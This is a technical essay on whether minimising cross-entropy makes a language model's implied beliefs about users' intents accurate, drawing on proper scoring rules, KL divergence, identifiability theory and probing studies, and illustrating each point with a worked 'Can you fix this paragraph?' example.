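# What cross-entropy training does and does not guarantee about a language model's beliefs over user intents

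## Language models, cross-entropy and what a belief about intent means

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to the words that might come next in a text. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that have gone through several stages of training. In the longest stage, developers adjust the model to predict a very large collection of documents as well as possible. People then use the model for something other than prediction. They type a request, often short and careless, and expect a reply that suits what they had in mind.

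If a model predicts text extremely well, are its guesses about what people want also correct? The answer matters to developers in practice. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic says it wants its model Claude to look for the "most plausible interpretation" of a request and to ask when the ambiguity is genuine. In one of its examples, someone who wants help with the flow of an essay probably does not want the content changed. To follow such guidance, a model needs roughly correct probabilities for what the person wants. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, report that language models avoid clarifying questions and so make wrong assumptions about what users want, though the study they cite dates from 2024.

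### Predicting text

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, a model returns a probability for every possible next token. In Jurafsky and Martin's illustration, "So long and thanks for" is followed by "all" with probability 0.44 and "the" with probability 0.33. To generate text, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats. Multiplying the probability of each token, given the tokens before it, gives the probability of a whole passage. A next-token predictor therefore also gives a probability for any longer continuation of any opening.

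The long first stage of training, called pretraining, produces a base model. Developers trained the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion adjustable numbers, or parameters, on more than 15 trillion tokens. Most of the text for openly documented models comes from snapshots of the web, from which developers remove duplicates and anything their quality and safety filters reject. The training text distribution is what remains, so it differs from the distribution of everything people write.

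During pretraining the model pays a penalty at each token: minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Averaged over a text of $T$ tokens, this is the cross-entropy loss:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln q(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $q$ stands for the model's probabilities and $x_t$ for the token at position $t$. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If the next word after "So long and thanks for" is "all", the penalty is $-\ln 0.44$, or 0.82 nats. If it is "the", the penalty is 1.11 nats. The penalty is much larger for a token the model thought unlikely, reaching 6.9 nats at a probability of one in a thousand. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities equal those of the training text distribution. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, call a model that achieves this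 an ideal estimator.

The formula has no term for a reader, a user or a purpose, so a model trained only on it may continue a request instead of answering it. When someone asked an early base model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it continued with a similar request about the theory of gravity. This is a sensible prediction, because instructions on the web often appear in lists of instructions. Developers deal with this in post-training by fine-tuning the model on example replies and then training it further on preferences or rewards.

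### A writer, a message and what comes next

To judge whether a model's guesses about people are right, we need an account of how people's wants get into text. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) gives a simple one. People have beliefs and desires, form an intention to communicate something, and put it into words, and only the words reach the training data. We write $i$ for the writer's intent, meaning whatever they want to get from the message, $x$ for the message, and $y$ for the text that follows. The intent stays hidden, but the message is evidence about it.

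This picture idealizes web text. Andreas grants that some text has no particular communicative intention behind it and that automated processes produced some of the rest. Many writers have also only partly decided what they want. The picture is still a reasonable starting point, because writers' confusion about their intents seems unlikely to make those intents easier to recover.

Take one message, "Can you fix this paragraph?", with a paragraph pasted underneath. Some people who write this want the errors corrected and everything else left alone (call this intent C). Others want a rewrite (R). Suppose that in the training text 70% of these writers want C and 30% want R. Suppose too that both kinds are equally likely to choose these words. Bayes' rule weights each intent by how common it is and by how often it leads to the message:

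$$p(i \mid x) = \frac{p(i)\,p(x \mid i)}{\sum_{i'} p(i')\,p(x \mid i')}$$

The second factor is the same for C and R, so reading the message does not change the odds, and $p(C \mid x) = 0.7$. The numbers in this example are hypothetical.

Now let $y$ be the writer's own next sentence. It may be narrow, a remark about spelling or grammar, or broad, a complaint about how the paragraph reads. Say that 90% of C writers go on with a narrow remark and 20% of R writers do. The share of narrow remarks in the training text is then $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.69$. The general form of this sum is

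$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_i p(i \mid x)\,p(y \mid x, i)$$

It matters here that the writer supplies the next sentence. A stranger replying on a forum sees the message but not the intent behind it, so the reply adds information about the intent only to the extent that the stranger knows something beyond the message.

Jiang (2023), in *A Latent Space Theory for Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, makes an optimistic argument from much the same picture. A message has ambiguity $\varepsilon$ if a reader can assign its true intention a probability of at least $1-\varepsilon$. Jiang proves that an ideal model's probability for any continuation then lies within $\varepsilon$ of the probability it would have if the intention were known. For a C writer in the example, $\varepsilon$ is 0.3, and the ideal model's 0.69 for a narrow remark is 0.21 away from the 0.9 that suits that writer. For an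 R writer, $\varepsilon$ is 0.7 and the distance is 0.49. The theorem holds in both cases, but it is reassuring only if $\varepsilon$ is small. Jiang argues that it must be, since a message that people often misread would be useless for communication. That seems hasty, because a request to fix a paragraph can be ambiguous and still useful if people can sort out the rest afterwards.

### The implied belief

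A base model outputs probabilities for text and none for intents. One can get from the former to the latter by running the last sum backwards. Keep $p$ for the training text distribution and $q$ for the model. Take the model's predictions $q(y \mid x)$ and look for the weights on the intents that would produce them:

$$q(y \mid x) = \sum_i q(i \mid x)\,p(y \mid x, i) \quad \text{for every } y$$

The weights $q(i \mid x)$ are the model's implied belief about the intent behind $x$. Ideally, as far as the training text goes, they would equal $p(i \mid x)$.

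In the example, a model that gives 0.69 to a narrow remark has an implied belief of 70% in C, because $(0.69 - 0.20)/(0.90 - 0.20) = 0.70$. A model that gives 0.55 has an implied belief of 50%. This twenty-point error in belief raises the average loss on this remark only from about 0.62 nats to 0.66. A model that gives 0.95 doesn't fit any weights, since even a population made up entirely of C writers would produce only 0.90, so its implied belief has to be taken from the nearest available weights.

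This calculation requires an observer who knows how each kind of writer continues. The network itself need not contain anything that corresponds to C or R, but there is a good precedent in statistics for still speaking of a belief. Bruno de Finetti studied exchangeable sequences, whose probability does not depend on the order of the observations. *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts* (2024) explains that, for these sequences, the hidden parameter is entirely a function of the infinite run of observations, and next-step predictions are enough to define a Bayesian model. So a belief about the parameter contains nothing beyond predictions about the data.

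Conversations are not exchangeable. "Fix this paragraph" followed by "leave the wording alone" is a different conversation from the same two sentences reversed. *Deep de Finetti* (2023) applies de Finetti's reasoning to the topics of documents and acknowledges that the theorem does not strictly cover natural text. Its experiments still recovered topic information from the encodings of GPT-2, Llama 2 and BERT. For requests to an assistant, the implied belief is therefore a convention with precedent in earlier work. Its advantage is that it refers to the same probabilities that the loss scores.

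### Representations, replies and answers to questions

Researchers often use "belief" in another sense, to mean a quantity they can read out of the network. They usually do this with a probe, a small predictor trained to recover some fact from the network's internal activations. Andreas trained a network on next-token prediction using an artificial encyclopedia of 10,000 documents. Some of the fictional authors held one set of propositions true, some held another, and the rest accepted both sets, contradictions included. No document named its author's type. After training, a linear probe on the activations at the fifth token identified the type 98% of the time. Setting the network's starting state to the average for the first type made it generate that type's propositions 89% of the time. In this artificial setting, then, the network encoded the author's type, and its predictions depended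 on that encoding.

The belief decoded from a language model's activations can differ from the belief its outputs imply. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studied models that recommend one of three flights in each of five rounds and see the user's preferred flight after each round. The models are not told the user's preferences over departure time, duration, stops and price. The researchers compared each model with an ideal Bayesian assistant on the flight it recommended, the probabilities it gave the three flights, and the belief about preferences that probes decoded from its activations. A model trained on the ideal assistant's recommendations matched them in 84% of cases, and one trained on users' true choices matched them in 69%. The second model's activations held more information about the user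 than its recommendations reflected. Across the models, the accuracy of the decoded belief did not significantly predict how close the flight probabilities came to the ideal ones. These results come from fine-tuned models on a narrow task.

A probe can also succeed by picking up simple features of the input. For example, a probe that detects C writers might only be detecting the word "typo" in the prompt. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing every probe score with a floor, which is what simple features of the input already predict, and a ceiling, which is what the full input could predict. Garg revisited four influential studies, including one on user demographics, and found that some of their claims hold up while the text itself largely explains others.

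Replies are poor evidence of belief for a different reason. Wagner and Abend point out that the way to be right as often as possible is to always give the most likely answer. In the example, an assistant that always corrects and never rewrites would suit 70% of the writers, and its replies would be the same whether its implied belief in C was 51% or 99%.

If we ask a model how likely it is that the writer wants a rewrite, its answer is more generated text, predicted from a different context, the question. The answer may be a good estimate, but it need not agree with the probabilities behind the model's other predictions, and a list of such estimates need not even add up to one. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) made this distinction for questions about language, comparing a model's answers with direct measurements of the probabilities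 it gives to words and sentences. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, then tested 21 open models on grammar and word prediction. They checked whether a model's answers predicted its own probabilities better than those of a near-identical model, and found no evidence of privileged access. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) cautions that a failure to find introspection is a null result. None of this work concerned users' intents, but it gives a reason to keep a model's stated belief separate from the one its predictions imply until someone shows that the two agree.

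### Three gaps

When an assistant receives "Can you fix this paragraph?", its implied belief in C should ideally equal the share of its own users who want C when they send that message. A low training loss does not guarantee this, for three separate reasons.

One gap is between the model and its training text. Real models have limited capacity and are trained on limited data, so a model's implied belief may be 50% where the text supports 70%.

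There is also a gap between text and intent. Suppose C and R writers carried on identically after the message, both making a narrow remark 69% of the time. Then every way of weighting C against R would yield the same predictions, so a model could match the training text exactly without its predictions favouring a 70% weight over any other.

The last is between the training authors and deployment users, the people who message the finished assistant. Wagner and Abend distinguish the source distribution, from which the data come, from the target distribution that someone wants to know about. They cite the finding that language models tend to predict green as the colour of bananas, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow. For requests, the two distributions can differ because different people are asking. If 60% of an assistant's users want a rewrite, a base model with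 an implied belief of 70% in C is right about its training authors but wrong about what most users want.

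## What minimising cross-entropy guarantees: a match to the training text

If cross-entropy reached its lowest possible value, there would be no gap between a model and its training text. The reason comes from work that predates language models, on how to judge people who state probabilities, such as weather forecasters.

### Scoring a forecast

A scoring rule assigns a number to a probability forecast based on what then happens. The statistician I. J. Good proposed one in a lecture to the Royal Statistical Society in September 1951, to encourage people to make accurate probability estimates. *Rational Decisions* (Good, 1992) reprints the resulting paper, which first appeared in 1952 and mentions a connection with information theory.

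The general definition used here is that of Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, the technical report behind their influential 2007 article of the same title. Let $S(q,p)$ be the average reward for forecasting $q$ when outcomes in fact follow $p$. The rule is proper if

$$S(p,p) \ge S(q,p) \quad \text{for all } p \text{ and } q$$

and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when $q = p$. Under a strictly proper rule, a forecaster who believes $p$ expects to lose by stating anything else. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) points out that most recent work reverses the sign, so that lower numbers are better. Language-model training does the same. Its penalty, $-\ln q(y)$ for an outcome $y$, is Good's logarithmic score with the sign reversed.

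Some scoring rules look sensible but are not strictly proper. In the "Can you fix this paragraph?" example, suppose for now that every C writer's next sentence is a narrow remark and every R writer's is a broad one. Predicting the remark is then the same task as predicting the intent. If 70% of writers want C, the average penalties for four possible forecasts of C are as follows.

| Penalty | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
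|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic: minus the log of the probability given to what happened | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.765 | infinite |
| Brier: squared errors, summed over both outcomes | 0.500 | 0.420 | 0.500 | 0.600 |
| Linear: one minus the probability given to what happened | 0.500 | 0.420 | 0.340 | 0.300 |
| Error rate of the likelier guess | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 |

The logarithmic and Brier penalties are strictly proper, meaning that each is lowest only at the true share. The linear penalty is improper because it is lowest at 1.0, so someone who believes C has a 70% chance does best by claiming certainty. The error rate is proper but not strictly so, because forecasts of 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0 all score the same. A model trained perfectly on either of these last two penalties could therefore have an implied belief in C far from 70%.

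### Entropy plus KL divergence

For the logarithmic penalty, a short calculation gives both the location of the minimum and the cost of missing it. Since $\ln q = \ln p - \ln (p/q)$, the average penalty splits in two:

$$-\sum_y p(y)\ln q(y) \;=\; \underbrace{-\sum_y p(y)\ln p(y)}_{\text{entropy } H(p)} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}}_{\text{KL divergence } D(p\,\|\,q)}$$

The entropy measures how unpredictable the text is in itself, and no model can lower it. The KL divergence is the extra cost of predicting with $q$ when the truth is $p$. It is never negative. To see this, use the fact that $\ln z \le z - 1$, with equality only at $z = 1$:

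$$-D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{q(y)}{p(y)} \;\le\; \sum_y p(y)\left(\frac{q(y)}{p(y)} - 1\right) \;\le\; 0$$

The sums run over outcomes with nonzero probability under $p$. Both inequalities become equalities only if $q$ equals $p$ everywhere, so the loss has exactly one minimum, at the true distribution. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) states the result in this form for language models.

In the table, a forecast of 0.7 has an average loss of $0.7 \times 0.357 + 0.3 \times 1.204 = 0.611$ nats. This is the entropy, the lowest average loss any forecast can achieve. A forecast of 0.9 has an average loss of 0.765 nats, and the difference of 0.154 is the KL divergence. The overconfident forecast lowers the loss on each C writer but raises the loss on each R writer from 1.204 to 2.303 nats.

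An inaccurate forecast can have a low loss, because the loss is the sum of the entropy and the KL divergence. If 95% of a different group of writers want C, a forecast of 0.7 has a loss of only 0.399 nats, well below 0.611, although the forecast is now badly wrong and half of that loss is KL divergence. Gneiting and Raftery give the same warning about comparing weather forecasts from different places or seasons, where differences in how predictable the weather is can be mistaken for differences in skill. Nobody knows the exact entropy of web text, so a developer cannot determine the remaining KL divergence from the training loss.

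### From whole documents to the next token

So far $y$ has been a single outcome, but the same result holds when it is an entire document. The logarithm turns the product of next-token probabilities into a sum. The KL divergence between the two distributions over documents then splits up token by token:

$$D\big(p(x)\,\|\,q(x)\big) = \sum_t \; \mathbb{E}_{x_{<t}\sim p}\; D\big(p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\,\|\,q(x_t \mid x_{<t})\big)$$

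Here $x_{<t}$ is the text before position $t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the openings that occur in the training text. No term can be negative, so the total is zero only if every term is zero. A model at the minimum therefore matches the training distribution's next-token probabilities after every opening that the distribution can produce, including one that ends with "Can you fix this paragraph?"

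The average over openings also limits the result. An opening that never occurs in the training text has no weight, so two models can both reach the minimum loss and disagree completely about what follows it. Every opening comes from a real document, so even when the model predicts the wrong token, training supplies the correct one before moving on. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) uses the standard term for this, teacher forcing. During pretraining the model never has to continue its own mistakes, and the theorem covers a conversation containing the model's own replies only to the extent that such conversations occur in the training text.

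The logarithmic score has a practical advantage over other strictly proper scores because it is local, meaning that it depends only on the probability assigned to what actually happened. When there are more than two possible outcomes, it is essentially the only strictly proper score with this property. Gneiting and Raftery credit the proof to José Bernardo in 1979. The Brier score needs the probability of every alternative. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are $10^{100}$ possible passages of 20 tokens, so computing the Brier score for whole passages is infeasible. Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, give this as the reason language modelling settled on the logarithmic score. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that locality also allows the score to be split into one score per token.

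Shao and colleagues got round the obstacle by applying the Brier score and another strictly proper score to each next token separately, where there are only as many alternatives as tokens in the vocabulary. They used these scores to train translation and summarisation models, and to fine-tune two LLaMA models, of 7 and 13 billion parameters, on 52,000 example instructions. They report that changing the loss alone could substantially improve the output. The same predictions minimise all these losses, so cross-entropy is not the only loss whose minimum matches the training text. The losses differ in how they score imperfect models. In the table, forecasts of 0.5 and 0.9 receive the same Brier penalty, but 0.5 receives the lower logarithmic penalty.

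Small changes to the training target change which forecast minimises the loss. Label smoothing, which Shao and colleagues discuss, mixes the true distribution with a uniform one to discourage overconfidence. With a smoothing factor of 0.1, the loss-minimising forecast in the two-outcome example falls from 0.70 to 0.68, so a model that reaches the minimum has a slightly wrong belief.

Training may not reach the minimum. *Attention Forcing for Sequence-to-sequence Model Training* (2019) lists three conditions: a powerful enough model, correct optimisation and enough data. The amount of data matters because developers have only a sample of the distribution. Matching the collected documents exactly would amount to memorising them, so the useful result is a match to the distribution they come from. For one idealised setting, *When can Optimally Trained Transformers Achieve Near-Lossless Token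 Prediction for non-Markovian Data?* (2026) divides the shortfall into parts due to finite memory, rounding, limited data and an insufficient network. The rest of this section assumes a model with no shortfall.

### How intent enters

Intent affects the best prediction even though the loss has no term for it. The probability $p(y \mid x)$ of a continuation in the training text is the average of $p(y \mid x, i)$ over the possible intents $i$, weighted by $p(i \mid x)$. This follows from probability theory alone and assumes nothing about networks. When the loss is at its minimum, the model's $q(y \mid x)$ equals that average. A perfect predictor therefore behaves as if it weighted each intent by how common it is among writers who send the message $x$ in the training text.

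The loss enforces those proportions more strongly when the next text reveals more about the writer's intent. With the original percentages, 90% of C writers and 20% of R writers continue with a narrow remark. The best forecast gives a narrow remark a probability of 0.69, for an average loss of 0.619 nats. A model with an implied belief of 90% in C would forecast 0.83, for an average loss of 0.678 nats. The mistake about intent therefore adds 0.059 nats, compared with 0.154 when the remark fully revealed the intent. If C and R writers continued in the same way, the mistake would add nothing to the loss.

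Suppose the writer makes a second remark, and each intent produces narrow and broad remarks at the same rates as before. After a narrow first remark, Bayes' rule raises the share of C writers from 70% to 91%, and the best forecast of another narrow remark is 0.84. After a broad first remark, the share of C writers drops to 23% and the forecast to 0.36. If a model ignored the first remark and gave 0.69 again, its average loss on the second would be 0.113 nats above the minimum. To reach the minimum, a model has to revise its predictions exactly as someone updating a belief about the writer would.

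Andreas's argument about authors rests on this kind of pressure. Documents on the web contradict one another, but each is mostly consistent, so the beginning of a document is evidence about its author and therefore about the rest of the text. An author who argues that rutabagas are sentient will probably make other claims that fit this belief. Andreas claims that, in predicting the next word, current models sometimes infer approximate, partial representations of an author's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations then influence what the models generate. He does not expect the model as a whole to hold any one author's views.

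Besides his artificial encyclopedia, Andreas draws on an experiment with real text that Alec Radford and colleagues published in 2017. They trained a network to predict the text of 82 million Amazon product reviews, without the star ratings. A single unit in the network tracked whether the reviewer was pleased, and it predicted whether film reviews were positive or negative with 92% accuracy. When the researchers held that unit at a high or low value, the network wrote favourable or unfavourable reviews. This is good evidence that training a network on prediction can produce a usable representation of something the author wanted to convey. But a reviewer's opinion is an easy case because it affects much of the review, so tracking it improves many predictions, whereas the intent behind a short request may affect only a few later words.

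The theorem concerns only a model's outputs, so whether a model that predicts accurately also has a particular internal representation is an empirical question. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) cites a proof that next-token training does not guarantee a "belief state", a summary of the text so far that is sufficient for predicting the rest. A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, has access to earlier tokens at every step, so it can predict well without keeping such a summary in one place. A calculation in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) shows another way to predict well without an explicit representation. In one of its synthetic tasks, the hidden variable is a table of probabilities for which symbol follows which. The ideal prediction averages over all possible tables,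 but a simple formula gives this average from the current symbol and counts of which symbols have followed it so far. A network could therefore compute the ideal prediction by counting, without representing any particular table.

*They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) gives more direct evidence on intent. It tests whether models that encode a sender's intent also act on it. In each of 120 messages, someone shares one of 60 things they have made, such as a birdhouse. An opening clause indicates whether they want it recognised or evaluated, and the rest of the message is the same either way. Kwon trained linear probes on the activations just before the reply and tested them on new wordings. On six instruction-tuned models, the largest with 14 billion parameters, the probes were right 100% of the time, while a classifier that used only the words did no better than chance. The probes were 99%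 accurate on two base models, so pretraining alone had produced the distinction. When the intent had to be inferred from context, such as a birthday present or a portfolio piece, accuracy on the six models was 87% to 95%, against 65% from the words. But when senders wanted recognition, three of the models withheld unsolicited feedback only 57% to 65% of the time, and the other three 82% to 93%. Kwon raised the first three to between 85% and 98% by adding a direction learned from the intent labels to their activations, which suggests that the information was available for the models to use. The paper is a preprint by one independent researcher, with mostly templated messages and fairly small models. Its main test also uses messages that nearly state the intent, so high probe accuracy on them doesn't show that a model would put 70% on C when the message is ambiguous. The poor replies can't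 be attributed to the pretraining loss either, because they came from models that had since gone through post-training.

### The training text as a camera's view

A perfect predictor reproduces the proportions found in a particular collection of documents. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) compares that collection to a camera's footage. The comparison builds on an earlier thought experiment in which a system predicts what a security camera will show in a vault that holds a diamond. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen with a picture of it in front of the lens, the system can still predict the footage perfectly. For a language model, the "camera" is the whole process that leads from the world to what people put on the internet and then, through scraping and filtering, to the training tokens.

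However well a model predicts its training text, it cannot learn from that text about intents that left no trace there. Someone who asks a colleague in person to fix a paragraph usually leaves no record. A forum user who wanted a rewrite, got a list of typos and closed the page in annoyance leaves a record much like that of a satisfied user. The weights $p(i \mid x)$ still have definite values in such cases, because the writers did want something, but the documents may contain little evidence of what it was.

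The same restriction applies to prompts. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish between conditioning on a fact and conditioning on an observation, and a prompt provides only an observation. If a developer adds the sentence "This writer only wants the errors corrected" above the message, an ideal model predicts what follows in documents where that sentence appears. Its predictions will suit C writers only if such sentences are usually true in the training text. In practice this may work well enough, since people seldom have a reason to lie about their editing preferences. Hubinger and colleagues also warn that, if all we know about a model is that it was trained to predict, it could behave in any way outside the training distribution. To predict its behaviour there, they assume that the model infers hidden states of the world from the text. This assumption may be plausible, but the loss doesn't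 guarantee it.

Developers choose much of what goes into the training text. According to the survey *Datasets for Large Language Models* (2024), the intended use of the final model determines which pretraining data they select, including its languages, subjects, sources and quality standards. Some developers also adjust how much each part of the data counts. *ESLM* (2025), a paper on selective pretraining, cites methods for rating document quality, reweighting samples during training and optimising the mixture of sources.

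Such choices can change the ideal belief about a request even when nobody is thinking about intent. Suppose the 70% share of C writers describes the web pages as collected, and all the R writers' requests come from fiction workshop sites. A developer who values literary prose counts documents from those sites twice. The ratio of C to R changes from 70 : 30 to 70 : 60. The share of C writers in the training text drops to 54%, and so does the implied belief of a model at the minimum, although the writers' intents haven't changed.

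A second developer who leaves the mixture alone gets a model with an implied belief of 70%. Both models match their training text perfectly, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either, because it doesn't involve users or usefulness. Which belief is more accurate for an assistant depends on who its users are. The theorem doesn't favour useful replies either. If a fifth of the forum answers to requests like this one were sarcastic, a model that minimises cross-entropy would give sarcastic answers a fifth of the probability.

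## When different intents produce the same text

A perfect predictor weights each intent by how common it is among the people who wrote the message. Knowing those weights would tell a developer much about what the writers wanted. But the model's prediction is a weighted sum over intents, and the loss depends only on that sum. If a model matches unlimited training text exactly, no remaining error can come from a small network or too few examples. Even then, whether anyone can work out the weights from the predictions depends on what the writers write next.

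### Intents that later text reveals, and intents it never does

"Can you fix this paragraph?" could be a request to correct the errors (C) or to rewrite the paragraph (R). Suppose that every writer eventually adds either "just the typos, please" or "please redo the whole thing". The 70% share of C writers could then be counted from the text, and a perfect predictor would reproduce it. The original message is still ambiguous, so a model that has to reply before the clarification will often be wrong about what a particular writer wants.

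If nobody ever clarifies, and C and R writers continue in the same way, every share of C writers fits the text equally well. In *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009) mention the general case, which is that when two hidden classes in a population behave identically, the observations determine only their combined share.

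In statistics, a hidden quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it. Here, neither the share of C writers nor the model's implied belief is identifiable. The same model can be described as having a 70% belief in C or a 50% belief in C.

A model's behaviour on openings that never occur in its training text is also non-identifiable, but that is a separate problem. In *Position*, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. When given openings that break this pattern, such as "abaa", it still balanced the letters 43.7% of the time. Two other versions, one given helpful extra training and the other misleading extra training, reached the same test loss but balanced the letters at very different rates. A researcher can tell these three models apart by testing them on such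 openings, but no prompt can separate two weightings of C and R that produce the same text.

### Counting thanks

Most real requests fall between these extremes. Writers with different intents behave somewhat differently afterwards, but nobody labels which writer had which intent. Inferring a 70% share of C writers from a 69% frequency of narrow remarks required knowing that C writers make such remarks 90% of the time and the others 20%. Someone who has only the text must estimate those rates as well as the share.

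Suppose that each person who asks for a fix receives several small corrections from a forum member, and may or may not say thanks after each one. A share $s$ of them want C and say thanks at rate $a$. The others say thanks at rate $b$. If each thanks depends only on the intent, the frequency of $k$ thanks in a row is

$$s\,a^k + (1-s)\,b^k$$

Two quite different populations can look the same for a while.

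| Population | One thanks | Two in a row | Three in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% want C; thanks rates of 80% and 40% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.288 |
| 20% want C; thanks rates of 100% and 50% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.300 |

If every thread ended after two corrections, both populations would produce exactly the same text, and so would many others. The frequency of one thanks fixes the average thanks rate at 0.6. The frequency of two in a row fixes how much the rate varies between people, since the variance is $0.40 - 0.6^2 = 0.04$. Any share $s$ then fits, provided that

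$$a = 0.6 + 0.2\sqrt{\frac{1-s}{s}}, \qquad b = 0.6 - 0.2\sqrt{\frac{s}{1-s}}$$

Both rates must lie between 0 and 1, so the share could be anywhere from 20% to 90%. The range is this wide even with unlimited data and the assumption that C writers say thanks more often.

A third correction settles the matter. Putting these rates into the formula for three thanks gives

$$0.288 + 0.008\,\frac{1-2s}{\sqrt{s(1-s)}}$$

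The frequency of three thanks falls steadily as $s$ rises, so each frequency corresponds to a single share. A perfect predictor of longer threads therefore has a definite implied belief. But training only weakly penalizes getting this belief wrong. If half the writers want C, a model that predicts as if only 20% did has an extra loss of about 0.005 nats in total over the three remarks.

Cai and Shi (2026), in *An Identifiability Theory of Masked Prediction*, found a more extreme version of this in models that learn by filling in blanks. If the training data mix code and prose, the overall share of code hardly affects what the missing words should be once the visible words show that a passage is code. Cai and Shi prove that, if training always leaves enough words visible, a model can be badly wrong about this share even as its extra loss shrinks exponentially with the amount of visible text.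 This is less of a problem for next-token prediction, because training also scores predictions made near the start of a document. The same principle still applies to requests, where a wrong share of C writers affects the loss only at points where the text so far leaves both C and R possible.

### Three independent signals

The jump from two signals to three is an instance of a general theorem, which Joseph Kruskal proved in the 1970s and Allman and colleagues extended. For each signal, draw up a table with one row per intent, listing the probability of each outcome. The Kruskal rank of a table is the largest number $I$ such that any $I$ of its rows are linearly independent. With $r$ intents, three signals determine all the shares and all the rates if

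$$I_1 + I_2 + I_3 \ge 2r + 2$$

With two intents, the right-hand side is 6. A table has rank 2 if its rows differ and rank 1 if they are the same, so each of the three signals must distinguish C from R at least slightly. Thanks meet this condition whenever $a$ and $b$ differ. Kruskal also pointed out that two signals never give a unique answer when there is more than one class.

More intents require more signals. Allman and colleagues prove that $2\lceil \log_2 r \rceil + 1$ yes-or-no signals are enough for $r$ intents, except in a vanishingly small part of the possible rates. The brackets mean rounding up, so four intents need five signals by this formula and a hundred need fifteen. Having at least as many equations as unknowns does not guarantee a unique solution. In an example that Allman and colleagues cite, three intents and four yes-or-no signals give 15 independent frequencies for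 14 unknowns, yet infinitely many solutions fit.

This is encouraging, but the theorem's conditions may not hold for real requests. The theorem assumes that the number of classes is known, and nobody has a list of the things people might want from a paragraph. It also recovers the classes without their labels. The data may show that half the writers say thanks 80% of the time and the other half 40% of the time, but the calculation doesn't identify which half wants the errors corrected.

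The most doubtful condition is that the signals are independent given the intent. Some people say thanks often, whatever their intent. Suppose that intent has no effect on thanks. Half the writers are polite and say thanks 80% of the time, half are curt and say it 40% of the time, and 70% of each half want C. The frequencies are again 0.60, 0.40 and 0.288. The calculation correctly finds two groups of equal size, but they are the polite people and the curt people. Reading the result as a 50% share of C writers would be wrong by 20 percentage points, even with unlimited data and a perfect fit.

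Some kinds of dependence are less damaging, such as when a writer who wanted only the typos fixed sees the corrected paragraph and decides it needs a rewrite. Allman and colleagues cover this case with a hidden Markov model, in which the hidden class changes from step to step with fixed probabilities and each observation depends only on the current class. With two classes and yes-or-no observations, three consecutive observations are still enough, apart from rare exceptions.

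Intents may also not fall into distinct classes. One writer might want mostly corrections with a little smoothing of the style, and the next slightly more smoothing. Cui and Xu (2026), in *Identifiability of Latent Variable Models with Flexible Latent Distributions*, study models that let the hidden quantity follow almost any distribution. They show that exact identifiability then fails almost everywhere, but that the remaining ambiguity shrinks faster than any inverse power of the number of observed variables. This may be nearly as good as identifiability for a long exchange with many informative remarks, but it is much less useful for a one-line request and a single reply.

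### Recovering concepts from next-token prediction

Some recent work reaches a more hopeful conclusion about language models in particular. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, ask whether predicting the next token is enough to learn the human concepts behind a text. In their model, hidden concepts $c$ generate both the context $x$ and the next token $y$. A language model turns the context into an internal vector $f(x)$ and computes its next-token probabilities from that vector. Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions,

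$$f(x) \approx A\,[\ln p(c_i \mid x)]_i + b$$

Here $c_i$ runs over every combination of concept values, $A$ is a fixed matrix and $b$ is a fixed vector. The internal vector is therefore approximately a linear transformation of the log-probabilities an ideal reader would assign to the concepts. If intents are concepts, this seems to be exactly what an assistant needs.

However, this result requires the model to match the true next-token probabilities and to have a varied enough vocabulary. The context and the next token must also be independent given the concepts, which is plausible only if the concepts include nearly everything that shapes the text, down to its grammar. Even then, the approximation becomes tight only as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero and some technical conditions hold. Here $\varepsilon$ is the total probability of all concept values other than the most likely one, given both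 the context and the next token.

An ambiguous request is far from that limit. If we keep the original rates for C and R writers and count a whole remark as the next token, $\varepsilon$ is 0.09 after a narrow remark and 0.23 after a broad one. If the two kinds of writer continue identically, $\varepsilon$ stays at 0.3. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a speaker's intent may shape a sentence and still be unobservable in the text.

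Another reason the theorem cannot pick out a weighting that the text leaves open is that its exact version, which includes a correction term, holds for any account of the hidden concepts that reproduces the text. If C and R writers write identically, an account with 70% C and one with 50% C both reproduce the text. The equation holds for both accounts, with the same internal vector but different $A$ and $b$.

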